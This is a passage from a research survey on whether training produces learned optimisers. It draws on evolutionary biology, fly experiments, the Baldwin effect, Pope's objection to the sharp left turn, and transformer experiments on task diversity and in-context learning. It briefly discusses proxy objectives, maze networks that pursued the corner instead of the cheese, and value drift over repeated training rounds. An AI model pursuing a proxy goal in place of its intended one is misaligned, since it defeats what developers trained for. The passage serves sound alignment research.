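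According to Arbital, people's goals correlated well with reproduction until brains began to share ideas through culture. People's general competence then grew very quickly and changed their circumstances so much that they were off-distribution and the old correlation broke down.

### One case among many lineages

Human evolution proves that a blind process selecting on a simple score can produce a general learner, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. All living species descend from common ancestors, so the lineages that led to oak trees, jellyfish and humans have been under selection for equally long. Bacteria have gone through far more generations than any of them. If enough selection always produced general intelligence, it should be common, but almost every lineage stayed specialised.

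The fact that general intelligence evolved once does not help us estimate how likely it was to evolve. Only a species with general intelligence can ask how it arises, so any species that asks will find at least one case, its own, whether the chance per lineage was one in ten or one in a billion.

Humans don't pursue the base objective of natural selection, but with more than eight billion people alive, they have so far done very well by it. Their history shows that a learner's objective can differ from the one it was selected for, but not that its score on the base objective must then collapse.

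In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues attribute the difference between lineages to the variety of the world. Selection can give a plant only simple fixed responses, because it has to tune them for a very wide range of situations. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response from what it senses at the time. This applies their budget model to biology. But plants live in the same varied world as animals, so variety alone doesn't explain why only animals evolved brains. A rooted organism can do little with a plan, and a brain takes a lot of energy to run.

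### When learning pays

Biologists have studied the narrower question of when selection favours learning over inborn responses. Most of this learning is simple, such as associating a smell with a bad taste, and falls far short of general intelligence. But it changes behaviour at run time, and researchers can experiment on it.

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens gave an influential answer, which *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises as saying that learning is useful when events change between generations but are regular within one. Selection can build in the right response if nothing changes between generations, and experience is no guide to what comes next if everything changes from moment to moment.

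An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An animal eats ten meals in its life and chooses each time between red and blue berries, only one of which is nourishing. One type of animal always picks red. Another tries a colour at random, then sticks with it or switches, depending on the result. Suppose the ability to learn uses up the energy of one nourishing meal. If the nourishing colour stays the same throughout its life, the learner gets an average of half a nourishing meal from its first try and nine from the rest, which leaves 8.5 after subtracting the energy used for learning.

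| Which berry is nourishing | Inborn preference for red | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Red in every generation | 10 | 8.5 |
| The same for life, but red in only half of generations | 5 | 8.5 |
| Random at every meal | 5 | 4 |

Learning wins only in the middle row. It would still win there if red were nourishing in 80% of generations, but not in 90%, since the break-even point is 85%. (The averages understate the danger of a fixed preference, because one generation without food can end a lineage.)

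Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, argue that change between generations isn't necessary. In their model, an animal has room for $m$ associations between a stimulus and a response. Selection sets how many of them, $g$, are inborn, and the rest of the memory is free for learning. The animal's average payoff is

$$f(g) = P_I\,\pi_C + (1-P_I)\big[P_L\,\pi_L + (1-P_L)\,\pi_U\big]$$

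where $P_I$ is the chance that it has an inborn response to the stimulus it meets, and $P_L$ is the chance that it remembers a learned response if it has no inborn one. The payoffs are $\pi_C$ for an inborn response, which is always correct, $\pi_L$ for a learned one and $\pi_U$ for a guess.

Suppose the payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the animal has ten memory slots. If the world contains only ten stimuli, inborn responses cover all of them and the payoff is 1. If it contains 1,000, ten inborn responses cover 1% of encounters and the payoff falls to about 0.51. An animal that uses all ten slots for learning can do much better if stimuli come in clusters. Suppose it meets the same five for a long time before moving on to another five, and forgets any it hasn't met in the last ten steps. It then remembers the current stimulus about 89% of the time, and its payoff is about 0.86. Without clusters,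 its memories are almost always of the wrong stimuli, and learning gains it nothing.

The 1,000 stimuli and their correct responses are the same in every generation. Learning is still useful because the animal has too little capacity to store them all. The same combination of task diversity and limited capacity can arise when developers train a model on a fixed dataset.

### Breeding flies that learn

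Direct tests of these ideas are rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that comparisons between species depend on assumptions about an often unknowable past, and that modellers define "change" in different ways. Experiments on fruit flies avoid some of these problems because researchers can control the flies' environment for dozens of generations.

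*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tested Stephens's conditions in flies. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral thesis that Stephens supervised, describes the design. The experiment varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best action was. Over 30 generations, the combination determined whether learning evolved, as the theory predicted.

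A second experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite. Selection had improved learning mainly for the cues that were useful, so even the ability to learn was partly specialised.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested whether learning can evolve when the right answer never changes (*The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, 2004). Flies chose between laying eggs on orange and pineapple jelly, and in some lines the researchers bred every generation only from eggs laid on orange. Half of these lines first had a period in which the pineapple jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that kills the larvae. A fly that remembered the taste would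 avoid pineapple hours later, when the quinine was gone. The other half never encountered quinine, so only an inborn preference could help them. The researchers repeated the procedure in other lines with the fruits reversed.

The experiment ran for 47 generations. The lines with a chance to learn became better learners, even though the same fruit was always the correct choice for them. A constant task can therefore favour learning, at least while inborn preferences are still far from ideal. Each treatment began with eight lines, but an insecticide accident destroyed 14 of the 39 remaining lines at generation 27. The later comparisons therefore rest on fewer populations than Mery and Kawecki planned.

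### The price of learning

Learning would evolve more often if it had no drawbacks. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) compared five lines of fruit flies they had bred for better learning over 57 generations with five they had not. They put 50 males and 50 females from each line in a cage and, for 24 days, used quinine to teach them to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. A matching cage from each line went through the same routine without quinine.

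From about day 12, females in the high-learning lines laid progressively fewer eggs than their relatives in the matching cages. The low-learning lines showed no detectable learning and no such decline, so the quinine was probably not the cause. About 70% of flies survived in every group. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning used energy or that conflicting memories interfered with the decision to lay. They had kept the flies short of food, which makes such effects easier to detect.

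The ability to learn may also harm flies even when they don't use it. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well when young. Selection for learning also seems to shorten lives. *The quick are the dead* lists shorter lives and weaker larvae among the drawbacks in flies bred to learn. The same study followed pheasants released into the wild and found that those slower to reverse a learned association survived for longer, though this correlation can't establish that quick learning caused the others to die sooner.

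These costs vary a good deal between species. *What are the costs of learning?* reports an experiment on parasitoid wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps and were just as fertile. The only sign of a cost was that their learning gradually returned to its original level once the breeders stopped selecting for it.

Learning can reduce the number of eggs an animal lays or shorten its life. Neural networks don't have these drawbacks, and most training scores don't count the energy they use. But a network that needs examples to learn will get the first cases wrong when a stored answer would have been right. Learning also uses some of a fixed amount of computation. The pressure against learning on a constant task might therefore be weaker in training than in animals, but it would not disappear.

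### From learning to instinct

If learning is useful but takes time and energy, selection on a constant task might favour it at first and later replace it with instinct. This is the *Baldwin effect*, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. An animal with part of an instinct can learn the rest, so it survives and passes the partial instinct on. What an animal learns doesn't change its genes, but over many generations selection builds in more of what its ancestors had to learn.

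Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the effect using organisms that each have a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is useful, the one with all 20 connections made. One gene controls each connection, and it has three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and a question mark leaves it to learning. An organism with even a single 0 therefore cannot succeed.

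Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the numbers. The population has 1,000 organisms, and on average half of the genes start as question marks, with the rest split evenly between 1 and 0. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the connections left to learning. If it finds the right combination on guess $i$, its fitness is

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

An organism with every connection inborn scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes would score no better than one with none, so selection could not favour one organism over another until the perfect combination appeared. With learning, among organisms with no zeros, those with more correct genes tend to succeed sooner and therefore leave more offspring.

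After 50 generations, the zeros had almost vanished, about 55% of genes were correct and 45% were still question marks. Hinton and Nowlan explain that question marks remained because the selection pressure to replace them weakened. The formula supports this explanation near the end of the process. An organism with nine question marks scores about 11.6 on average, while one with five scores about 19.4 because it needs only about 32 guesses on average. Replacing the last question mark raises the score only from 19.96 to 20. When Inman Harvey ran the simulation for 500 generations, inborn answers kept replacing question marks, but the question marks never quite disappeared.

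Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and thought that mating would break up any perfect combination that arose. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, show that this was wrong. A perfect organism gets 20 times as many matings as the others, and each mating has about a 1 in 19 chance of passing on the full combination, so the organism leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. In their simulations without learning, the perfect combination took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. They calculate that in an unlimited population that reproduces asexually, it would take over in about 15 generations. Evolution can therefore find the inborn solution without learning if it searches enough, so learning helps most when search is limited.

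There is little evidence for the Baldwin effect in real organisms, and Santos and colleagues know of no clear case. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment on fruit preference in flies, a chance to learn strengthened the inborn preference for pineapple but weakened the one for orange. Learning can therefore speed up the evolution of an instinct or slow it down. Perhaps it slows it down because a fly that has learned the right choice no longer needs an inborn preference for it.

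These results suggest that when an AI is trained on a fixed task, a general learner that appears early may not last. More training on that task could replace run-time learning with ready-made answers, and researchers have seen small transformers go back to task-specific solutions in this way. Turney conjectured that the pattern would appear wherever two linked searches run at once, with or without evolution, but did not test it on other methods.

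Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that their organisms must be able to recognise success before learning can help. The simulation gives them perfect recognition. Real animals have to rely on signals such as taste and pain, which selection favoured because they correlated with fitness. A fly relies on such a signal when it avoids harmless pineapple jelly because the jelly tasted bitter that morning. Learning by trial and error therefore adds a criterion of success separate from the base objective, and that criterion can be a proxy objective.

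### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that forecasts about AI should not draw on evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) addresses the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly become general while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope argues that the leap in human abilities happened because evolution works on two levels, in a way that AI training does not.

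Selection adjusts the genome once per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one selection makes to the genome. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass on some of their learning by teaching their children. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

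On this view, human abilities took off because culture let the learning of steadily improving brains accumulate and spread to more subjects, not because selection suddenly found a much more general algorithm. Developers have no similar untapped potential to release, because they already use most of their computing power to adjust one large network directly. Pope points to a meta-learning method, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. The method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learning than on the outer process, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner part.

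Pope makes a similar objection to the argument about goals. A modern person grew up in a city, as what Pope calls a "fresh version of the same system", and learned values from different experiences, rather than bringing a finished set from the savanna. The brain's own training signals don't include reproductive fitness. Selection also can't intervene during a lifetime to correct someone who is learning the wrong things, whereas developers can correct a network's behaviour throughout its training.

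Hubinger and colleagues had noted in 2019 a related difference, that evolution builds a brain through what they call an information funnel and gradient descent does not. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't list every connection. They have to specify a compact way of growing and training a brain, which favours learning. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so AI training may favour general learners less strongly than evolution did.

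### Where the comparison survives

Pope's objection works well against predictions about the speed of AI progress, and against simply inferring that gradient descent will do what evolution did. It is weaker against the danger of proxy objectives, which doesn't depend on a two-level process. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the maze networks that went to the corner instead of the cheese. These networks were trained in one environment and then tested in another without further learning, a sequence that Pope says human history lacks.

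Each person learns anew, but the genome that sets up this learning comes from earlier environments. A taste for sugar helped ancestors who rarely found any, and children are still born with it in cities full of sweets. An AI that learned at run time from an internal signal of success could have a similar mismatch, because training would have shaped that signal under conditions that may differ from those in which the AI is used.

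Many language models learn at run time, through in-context learning, and lose what they have learned when the conversation ends. Gradient descent then roughly corresponds to selection in Pope's account, and the conversation to a lifetime. In that account most learning happens within the lifetime, but a large model trains on trillions of words and reads only a tiny fraction of that number in any conversation, so most of its learning happens in training. Next-word training also scores every prediction, whereas selection depends only on surviving offspring. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to evolution when it scores only the final result, because many different ways of learning during the task could earn the same reward.

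Memory that lasts beyond a conversation would strengthen the comparison. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next was completely hypothetical. Some language models now do something similar outside their weights, by saving notes and reading them in later sessions. If other models inherit the notes, learning accumulates across otherwise separate lifetimes, as it does in human culture.

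Pope accepts that AI systems could start such a process by improving their own training data. He considers this riskier than having them improve training methods, because a model could drift from human values over repeated rounds. He still expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model on an action mostly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations, and because a model can't keep refining its data indefinitely without collecting new evidence from the world. He is less confident about the indirect effects of training each model on the output of the last, especially over many rounds.

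## Experiments that vary how many tasks a model is trained on

Researchers can generate as many tasks of one kind as they want, train copies of a small neural network on ten or ten thousand of them, and test each copy on tasks it wasn't trained on. This is close to rerunning evolution with more or fewer tasks to see how the animals would have differed, which nobody can do. These experiments grew out of work on meta-learning, or learning to learn.

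### Learning with the weights fixed

An early demonstration used *two-armed bandits*, gambling machines with two levers. Each lever pays out with a probability unknown to the player, who has to find the better lever without wasting too many pulls on the worse one. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on 20,000 rounds of 100 pulls each. The payout probabilities changed between rounds. The network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase the total reward.

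The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new rounds. The best five of 100 training configurations lost less reward, on average, than two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the optimal strategy. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance. Since the weights could no longer change, the network must have learned using its memory.

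The network's way of learning differed from the training that produced it. In a version with 11 levers, one lever always paid badly, but the amount it paid showed which of the others paid best. The trained network pulled it once and then went straight to the best lever. In another test, the network chose between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which gave a reward. Successful networks had to guess on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on. But training did not find this solution reliably, and even with the better of two architectures and the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the top level of performance.

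*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposed that something similar happens in the brain, where dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner in its own right. The paper's simulated network learned faster when payouts were changing quickly, as people do. Its learning rates at run time were thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. *RL²* (2016), a parallel project at OpenAI, also produced networks that learned new bandit problems about as well as human-designed algorithms, and extended the method to navigation from visual input.

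These networks still learned behavior fitted to their training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some on linked levers, whose payout probabilities always added to one, so that a bad left lever meant a good right one. Compared with networks trained on independent levers, these networks did better on linked levers but worse on independent ones, where the link they relied on did not exist.

Harder tasks did not make the learning more general either. Networks trained on the hardest linked bandits, with payout probabilities of 40% and 60%, did relatively poorly on the other linked bandits. Networks trained on easier ones did about as well on the hardest bandits as networks trained specifically on them. This is weak evidence against treating difficulty as a substitute for diversity, although a bandit with close odds is difficult in a much simpler way than the mathematics Thane Ruthenis had in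 mind.

### The dispute over Botvinick's claim

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued over whether these results were evidence that training tends to produce learned optimisers. The argument began with Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, which summarised an interview with Botvinick, a co-author of both papers by Wang and colleagues. Botvinick said that his group had not set out to create a second learning algorithm, and that one appeared whenever a system had a memory and its weights were trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks. Scholl understood him to think that learning algorithms very readily produce other learning algorithms, and at least one reader concluded that learned optimisers were likely and hard to avoid.

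Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from elementary theory. The best way to play an unknown bandit depends on earlier payouts, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so a network with memory will learn to use earlier payouts. A network trained to play Pong learns to use the ball's position for much the same reason. Shah agreed that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but thought the result should not change anyone's mind about AI risk.

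Evan Hubinger agreed that the finding wasn't new and said it wasn't evidence about the networks' internal structure. Scholl found this puzzling, because Hubinger and colleagues had written in 2019 that these experiments came closer to producing learned optimisers than any other existing research.

Scholl also pointed to an experiment in which a network seemed to plan. Going left leads to room A 75% of the time and room B 25% of the time, and going right does the reverse. One room pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes between rounds. Suppose an agent goes left, lands in room B by chance, and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions will go left again. An agent that uses a model of the task will go right, because that is more likely to lead back to room B. The trained network behaved like the second agent, although its training method used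 no model of the task.

But the network could have done this without planning. It only needed to go right if it had just been rewarded in room B or gone unrewarded in room A, and left otherwise. Since the odds of reaching each room never changed, training could store this rule in the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that other interpretations of the behaviour were possible.

Much of the dispute was about definitions. If learning at run time makes something a learned optimiser, these networks qualify. But as Shah pointed out, any generally intelligent system would also qualify, so finding one more example hardly changes the odds. If a learned optimiser has to search, we can't show from the networks' behaviour on bandits that they qualify.

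In the 2018 simulations, about 37% of the units in the network's memory tracked how quickly the payouts were changing. This suggests that the network did more than repeat whatever had just won, which one sceptic had proposed might be all it did. It doesn't show that the network searched, since an algorithm can keep a running estimate of each lever's payout and pull the lever with the highest estimate without searching.

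Another comment in the discussion was that the network's objective, if it had one, would probably remain recognisable as a special case of the base objective, because training had kept the inner algorithm for earning more reward on the training task. This was especially likely because the researchers gave the network the true reward as an input. It therefore needed no substitute signal, unlike a fruit fly, which has to judge food by a taste that may mislead it.

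### Storing tasks or learning them

Most of the bandit experiments drew new probabilities for every round, so they don't show how many tasks a network needs before it can learn new ones. One exception used only two tasks, one where the left lever paid out 90% of the time and the right lever 10%, and one where these were reversed. Networks trained on these two tasks did well on linked bandits with any probabilities. But for linked bandits, the task-specific solution and the general one are nearly the same, because either way the network only has to work out which lever is better. To tell the two solutions apart, researchers need tasks where stored answers fail on new cases.

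The standard design is to pick $K$ tasks from a large family, train a transformer on only those tasks, and test it on new tasks from the same family. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, $\mathbf{w}$. An example consists of eight random numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, and a label, $y$, which is the sum of each number times its corresponding weight, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each label before seeing it. The examples are always new, so the transformer can memorise tasks but not individual examples.

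There are two natural ways to make these predictions. A memorising predictor stores the $K$ training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples so far, and averages them, giving far more weight to those that fit well:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

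A general predictor stores no tasks and works out the hidden weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. With the inputs seen so far as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in $\mathbf{y}$, its estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{gen}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}$$

The difference is easiest to see with a single hidden weight. Suppose there are two training tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The first example has $x = 1$, the second has $x = 2$, and both labels happen to be free of noise.

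| True weight | Examples seen | Memorising estimate | General estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (a training task) | 2 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| 3 (a new task) | 1 | 1.000 | 2.40 |
| 3 (a new task) | 2 | 1.000 | 2.86 |

The memorising predictor identifies a training task almost at once, but its estimate for the new task never goes above 1, because 1 is the closest weight it has stored. The general predictor is slower on the training task but much better on the new one.

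The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite $K$. A process that selected purely for low training loss, with no limits on what it could find or store, would therefore always end up with it. As $K$ grows, the stored tasks cover more of the range of possible tasks, and the two predictors become more alike.

### The diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 128 million sequences each, varying only the number of tasks the sequences came from. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, nearly perfect on training tasks and poor at new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did, and became far better than it at new tasks but slightly worse on the training tasks.

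The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences per task. The extra data made the transformer more like the memorising predictor when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. The threshold lies between those two numbers. A transformer just above it had seen nearly 4,000 sequences from every training task, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise the tasks.

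Since memorising would have scored better, the training score alone can't explain why the model learned the general solution. A plausible explanation is that the general solution has a shorter description, since a list of 32,768 tasks takes 262,144 numbers and the procedure for ridge regression is far shorter. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, significantly lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider ones raised it. A smaller transformer with four layers changed its behaviour at only about 2,900 tasks. These results fit the theoretical argument that general algorithms have an advantage when tasks are diverse and storage is limited. A developer who makes a network larger without adding tasks may therefore get more memorisation.

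### Learning from unfamiliar images

A year earlier, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change with images. For each task, they took a standard collection of handwritten digits, applied the same random scramble to every image's pixels, and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might count as a 7. The transformer saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to classify the next one.

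With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. It classified images from training tasks well from the start and did not improve as it saw more examples, because the way an image is scrambled can be enough to identify its task. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify the task, so it improved as it saw more of them, but only on training tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks. In the regression experiments, a single input contains no information about the task, so even the memorising predictor has to identify the task from examples, as Kirsch's transformers did with an intermediate number of tasks.

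The largest transformers also learned from types of image they had not been trained on. The table shows their accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples, when random guessing would get 10%. It also shows the accuracy of a network updated by gradient descent after every example and of a recurrent network trained on the same scrambled digits.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | Recurrent network |
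|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 25% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 15% | 10% | 11% |

A transformer trained only on scrambled digits learned to classify clothing as well as one trained on scrambled clothing. All of these methods had difficulty learning either photographic collection from 99 examples.

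The recurrent network's weakness suggests that memory is important. It has to compress all earlier examples into a state of fixed size, while a transformer can access every example. Kirsch and colleagues found that these learners were limited by the size of the memory available for the next prediction rather than by the number of weights, which is usually thought to limit ordinary networks. They also compared the transformer with an ordinary classifier that processed one image at a time and so could not learn from examples. The number of tasks this classifier could handle rose only in proportion to its size.

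A larger network has more room for a general procedure but also for stored answers, as the theoretical arguments suggested. This may be why Kirsch and colleagues found general learning only in larger networks, while Raventós and colleagues, whose smallest networks could already perform regression, found that larger ones needed more tasks to learn generally.

### Models that researchers can solve

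Since 2023, theorists have studied networks simple enough that the outcome of training can be calculated. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the whole course of training for a transformer with a single simplified layer. The general solution in this network multiplies each example's input by its label, averages the results, and uses that average to predict the next label. With inputs of ten numbers, the network has 110 relevant weights.

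Bai and Huang trained a network on either 10 or 100 sequences, each from a different task. With 10, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. Ten sequences put only ten constraints on 110 weights, so the network could satisfy them all without coming near the general solution. With 100, the error on new tasks fell steadily. Each added sequence also added a task, so the experiment doesn't separate task diversity from the amount of data.

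Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) do separate them in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. They compare two simple networks on nonlinear tasks whose inputs are 32 numbers each. The "feature learner" works on the inputs directly, with 1,024 attention weights, and learns a nonlinear adjustment to its output. The "kernel learner" first expands each input into 559 fixed features and has 312,481 attention weights. Gu and colleagues trained both on only 24 tasks and varied the number of training sequences. Always guessing the average label would give an error of about 1 on their scale.

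| Network | Sequences | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Feature learner | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Kernel learner | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

Training on over 30 times as much data helped both networks on the training tasks but made little difference to the kernel learner on new ones. Gu and colleagues derived formulas that closely matched their simulations and predicted errors on new tasks of about 0.36 and 0.67 even with unlimited sequences. These errors remain partly because tasks in this family can point in any of 32 independent directions and 24 tasks can cover at most 24 of them, so no amount of data from those tasks contains information about the rest.

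With enough sequences, the kernel learner did better than the other learner on training tasks, but it remained much worse on new ones. Its advantage on training tasks disappeared as the number of tasks grew. Both the number of training tasks and the way a network represents its inputs can therefore matter, and two networks with similar training scores may differ greatly in how general they are.

### General over one family

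In all of these experiments, "general" means general over a family of tasks that the researchers defined. Raventós and colleagues drew their transformers' new tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, and every task was a linear regression with eight weights. Kirsch and colleagues went further by changing the type of image, but their transformers still only matched images to labels. A network that is general over tasks can still depend on incidental features of its training. Gu and colleagues found that their feature learner could get worse when given more examples than in training, because its final adjustment suited series of a certain length.

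These experiments also don't establish the number of tasks above which a language model will become a general learner. The threshold changed with the size of the network, the strength of weight decay and the number of hidden weights in each task. Raventós and colleagues chose regression partly because the tasks in ordinary text are too varied and poorly defined for this kind of analysis. Nobody has a natural way to decide whether two web pages count as the same task, and Hubinger and colleagues had the same difficulty counting the instances in their budget model.

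The experiments also provide only limited evidence about objectives. A transformer that performs ridge regression learns at run time, but it only outputs an estimate of the next label. One can describe ridge regression as minimising an error, but, like Gauss-Jordan elimination, it doesn't require comparing alternatives. The transformer can't choose which examples it receives, and it doesn't need to represent the effects of its predictions. The bandit networks come closer to having an objective about the world, since they choose actions and will give up some reward to gain information. However, their world consists of a few levers, and estimating each lever's reward is enough to play well. Training on more diverse tasks can therefore turn a network that stores answers into one that learns, without giving it any goal beyond the current task.

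## Experiments that vary how long a model is trained

The simplest way to increase training pressure is to train on the same tasks for longer, either with new examples of those tasks or by repeating the same ones. Transformers trained on a steady supply of new examples have learned to use the examples in their input and later gone back to stored answers. Networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples have stored the answers first and found a general rule much later.

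### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task with two possible solutions. They took 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each, and gave every character a permanent label. The transformer saw eight drawings with their labels and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformer could find a match and copy its label. Since the labels never changed, it could also store the label of every character in its weights and ignore the eight drawings.

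Two tests distinguished between these solutions. In one, the researchers relabelled two characters as 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so only copying could beat chance. In the other, none of the eight drawings matched the ninth, so only stored labels could help.

Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the stored-label test slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the decline. An earlier experiment with the same set-up did not show the decline because it ended after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

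Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Adding more characters slowed it, and helped more than adding drawings of each character. With 256,000 labelled drawings, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for the length of the runs, although too strong a penalty brought it back. The penalty worked when applied to the parts of the transformer thought to store facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers, which compare and copy parts of the input.

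### What replaces it

The pattern resembles the Baldwin effect, in which inborn answers gradually replace learned ones, but what replaces in-context learning is not simply a list of stored answers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the decline in a much smaller, two-layer transformer that saw only two labelled drawings before the one it had to label. They then swapped the two labels to test whether the network was copying from its input, which would give the swapped label, or relying on its memory, which would give the old one.

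The transformer mostly copied at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the transformer gave the old label. But when that label was missing from the input, the transformer did barely better than chance. It had learned which label belonged to each character, and used this to choose between the labels in the input.

The two strategies shared most of their machinery. When one replaced the other, the first layer took on a new role, but the second layer, which copies a label to the output, hardly changed. This sharing also helped in-context learning to appear. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only copying could work, a new network made very little progress. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on permanent labels. In this case, training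 on labels that could be memorized made in-context learning easier.

In-context learning lasted to the end of training when one of the labelled drawings was identical to the drawing the network had to label, rather than a different drawing of the same character. This held in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one. Singh and colleagues suggest that matching two different drawings is slightly unreliable, which gives stored labels a small advantage in the training score. An exact match removes that advantage, so the network keeps the strategy it learned first. On this explanation, long training wears away in-context learning only because it gives the network time to pick up small gains in score.

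### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and the decline as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the training tasks and how complex it is. One of its settings is the urn problem from probability textbooks. Each of $D$ urns contains balls of several colours in its own random proportions. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from one of these urns, and the transformer is trained to predict the next colour.

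The two predictors from the regression experiments have counterparts here. The memorising predictor stores the proportions of all $D$ urns. The general predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds one to each count, so an unseen colour never gets zero probability. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest of the balls in each are blue.

| Urn | Balls drawn so far | Memorising predictor's chance of red | General predictor's chance of red |
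|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red (a training urn) | 4 red, 1 blue | 79% | 71% |
| 55% red (a new urn) | 55 red, 45 blue | 80% | 55% |

Even a hundred balls from the new urn leave the memorising predictor almost certain that it has the 80% urn.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of these two predictions. After $t$ training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

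$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\big(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}\big) - \log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

and its weight in the average is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. $L$ is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks. $C$ is its complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the size of the result. They fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of trained transformers.

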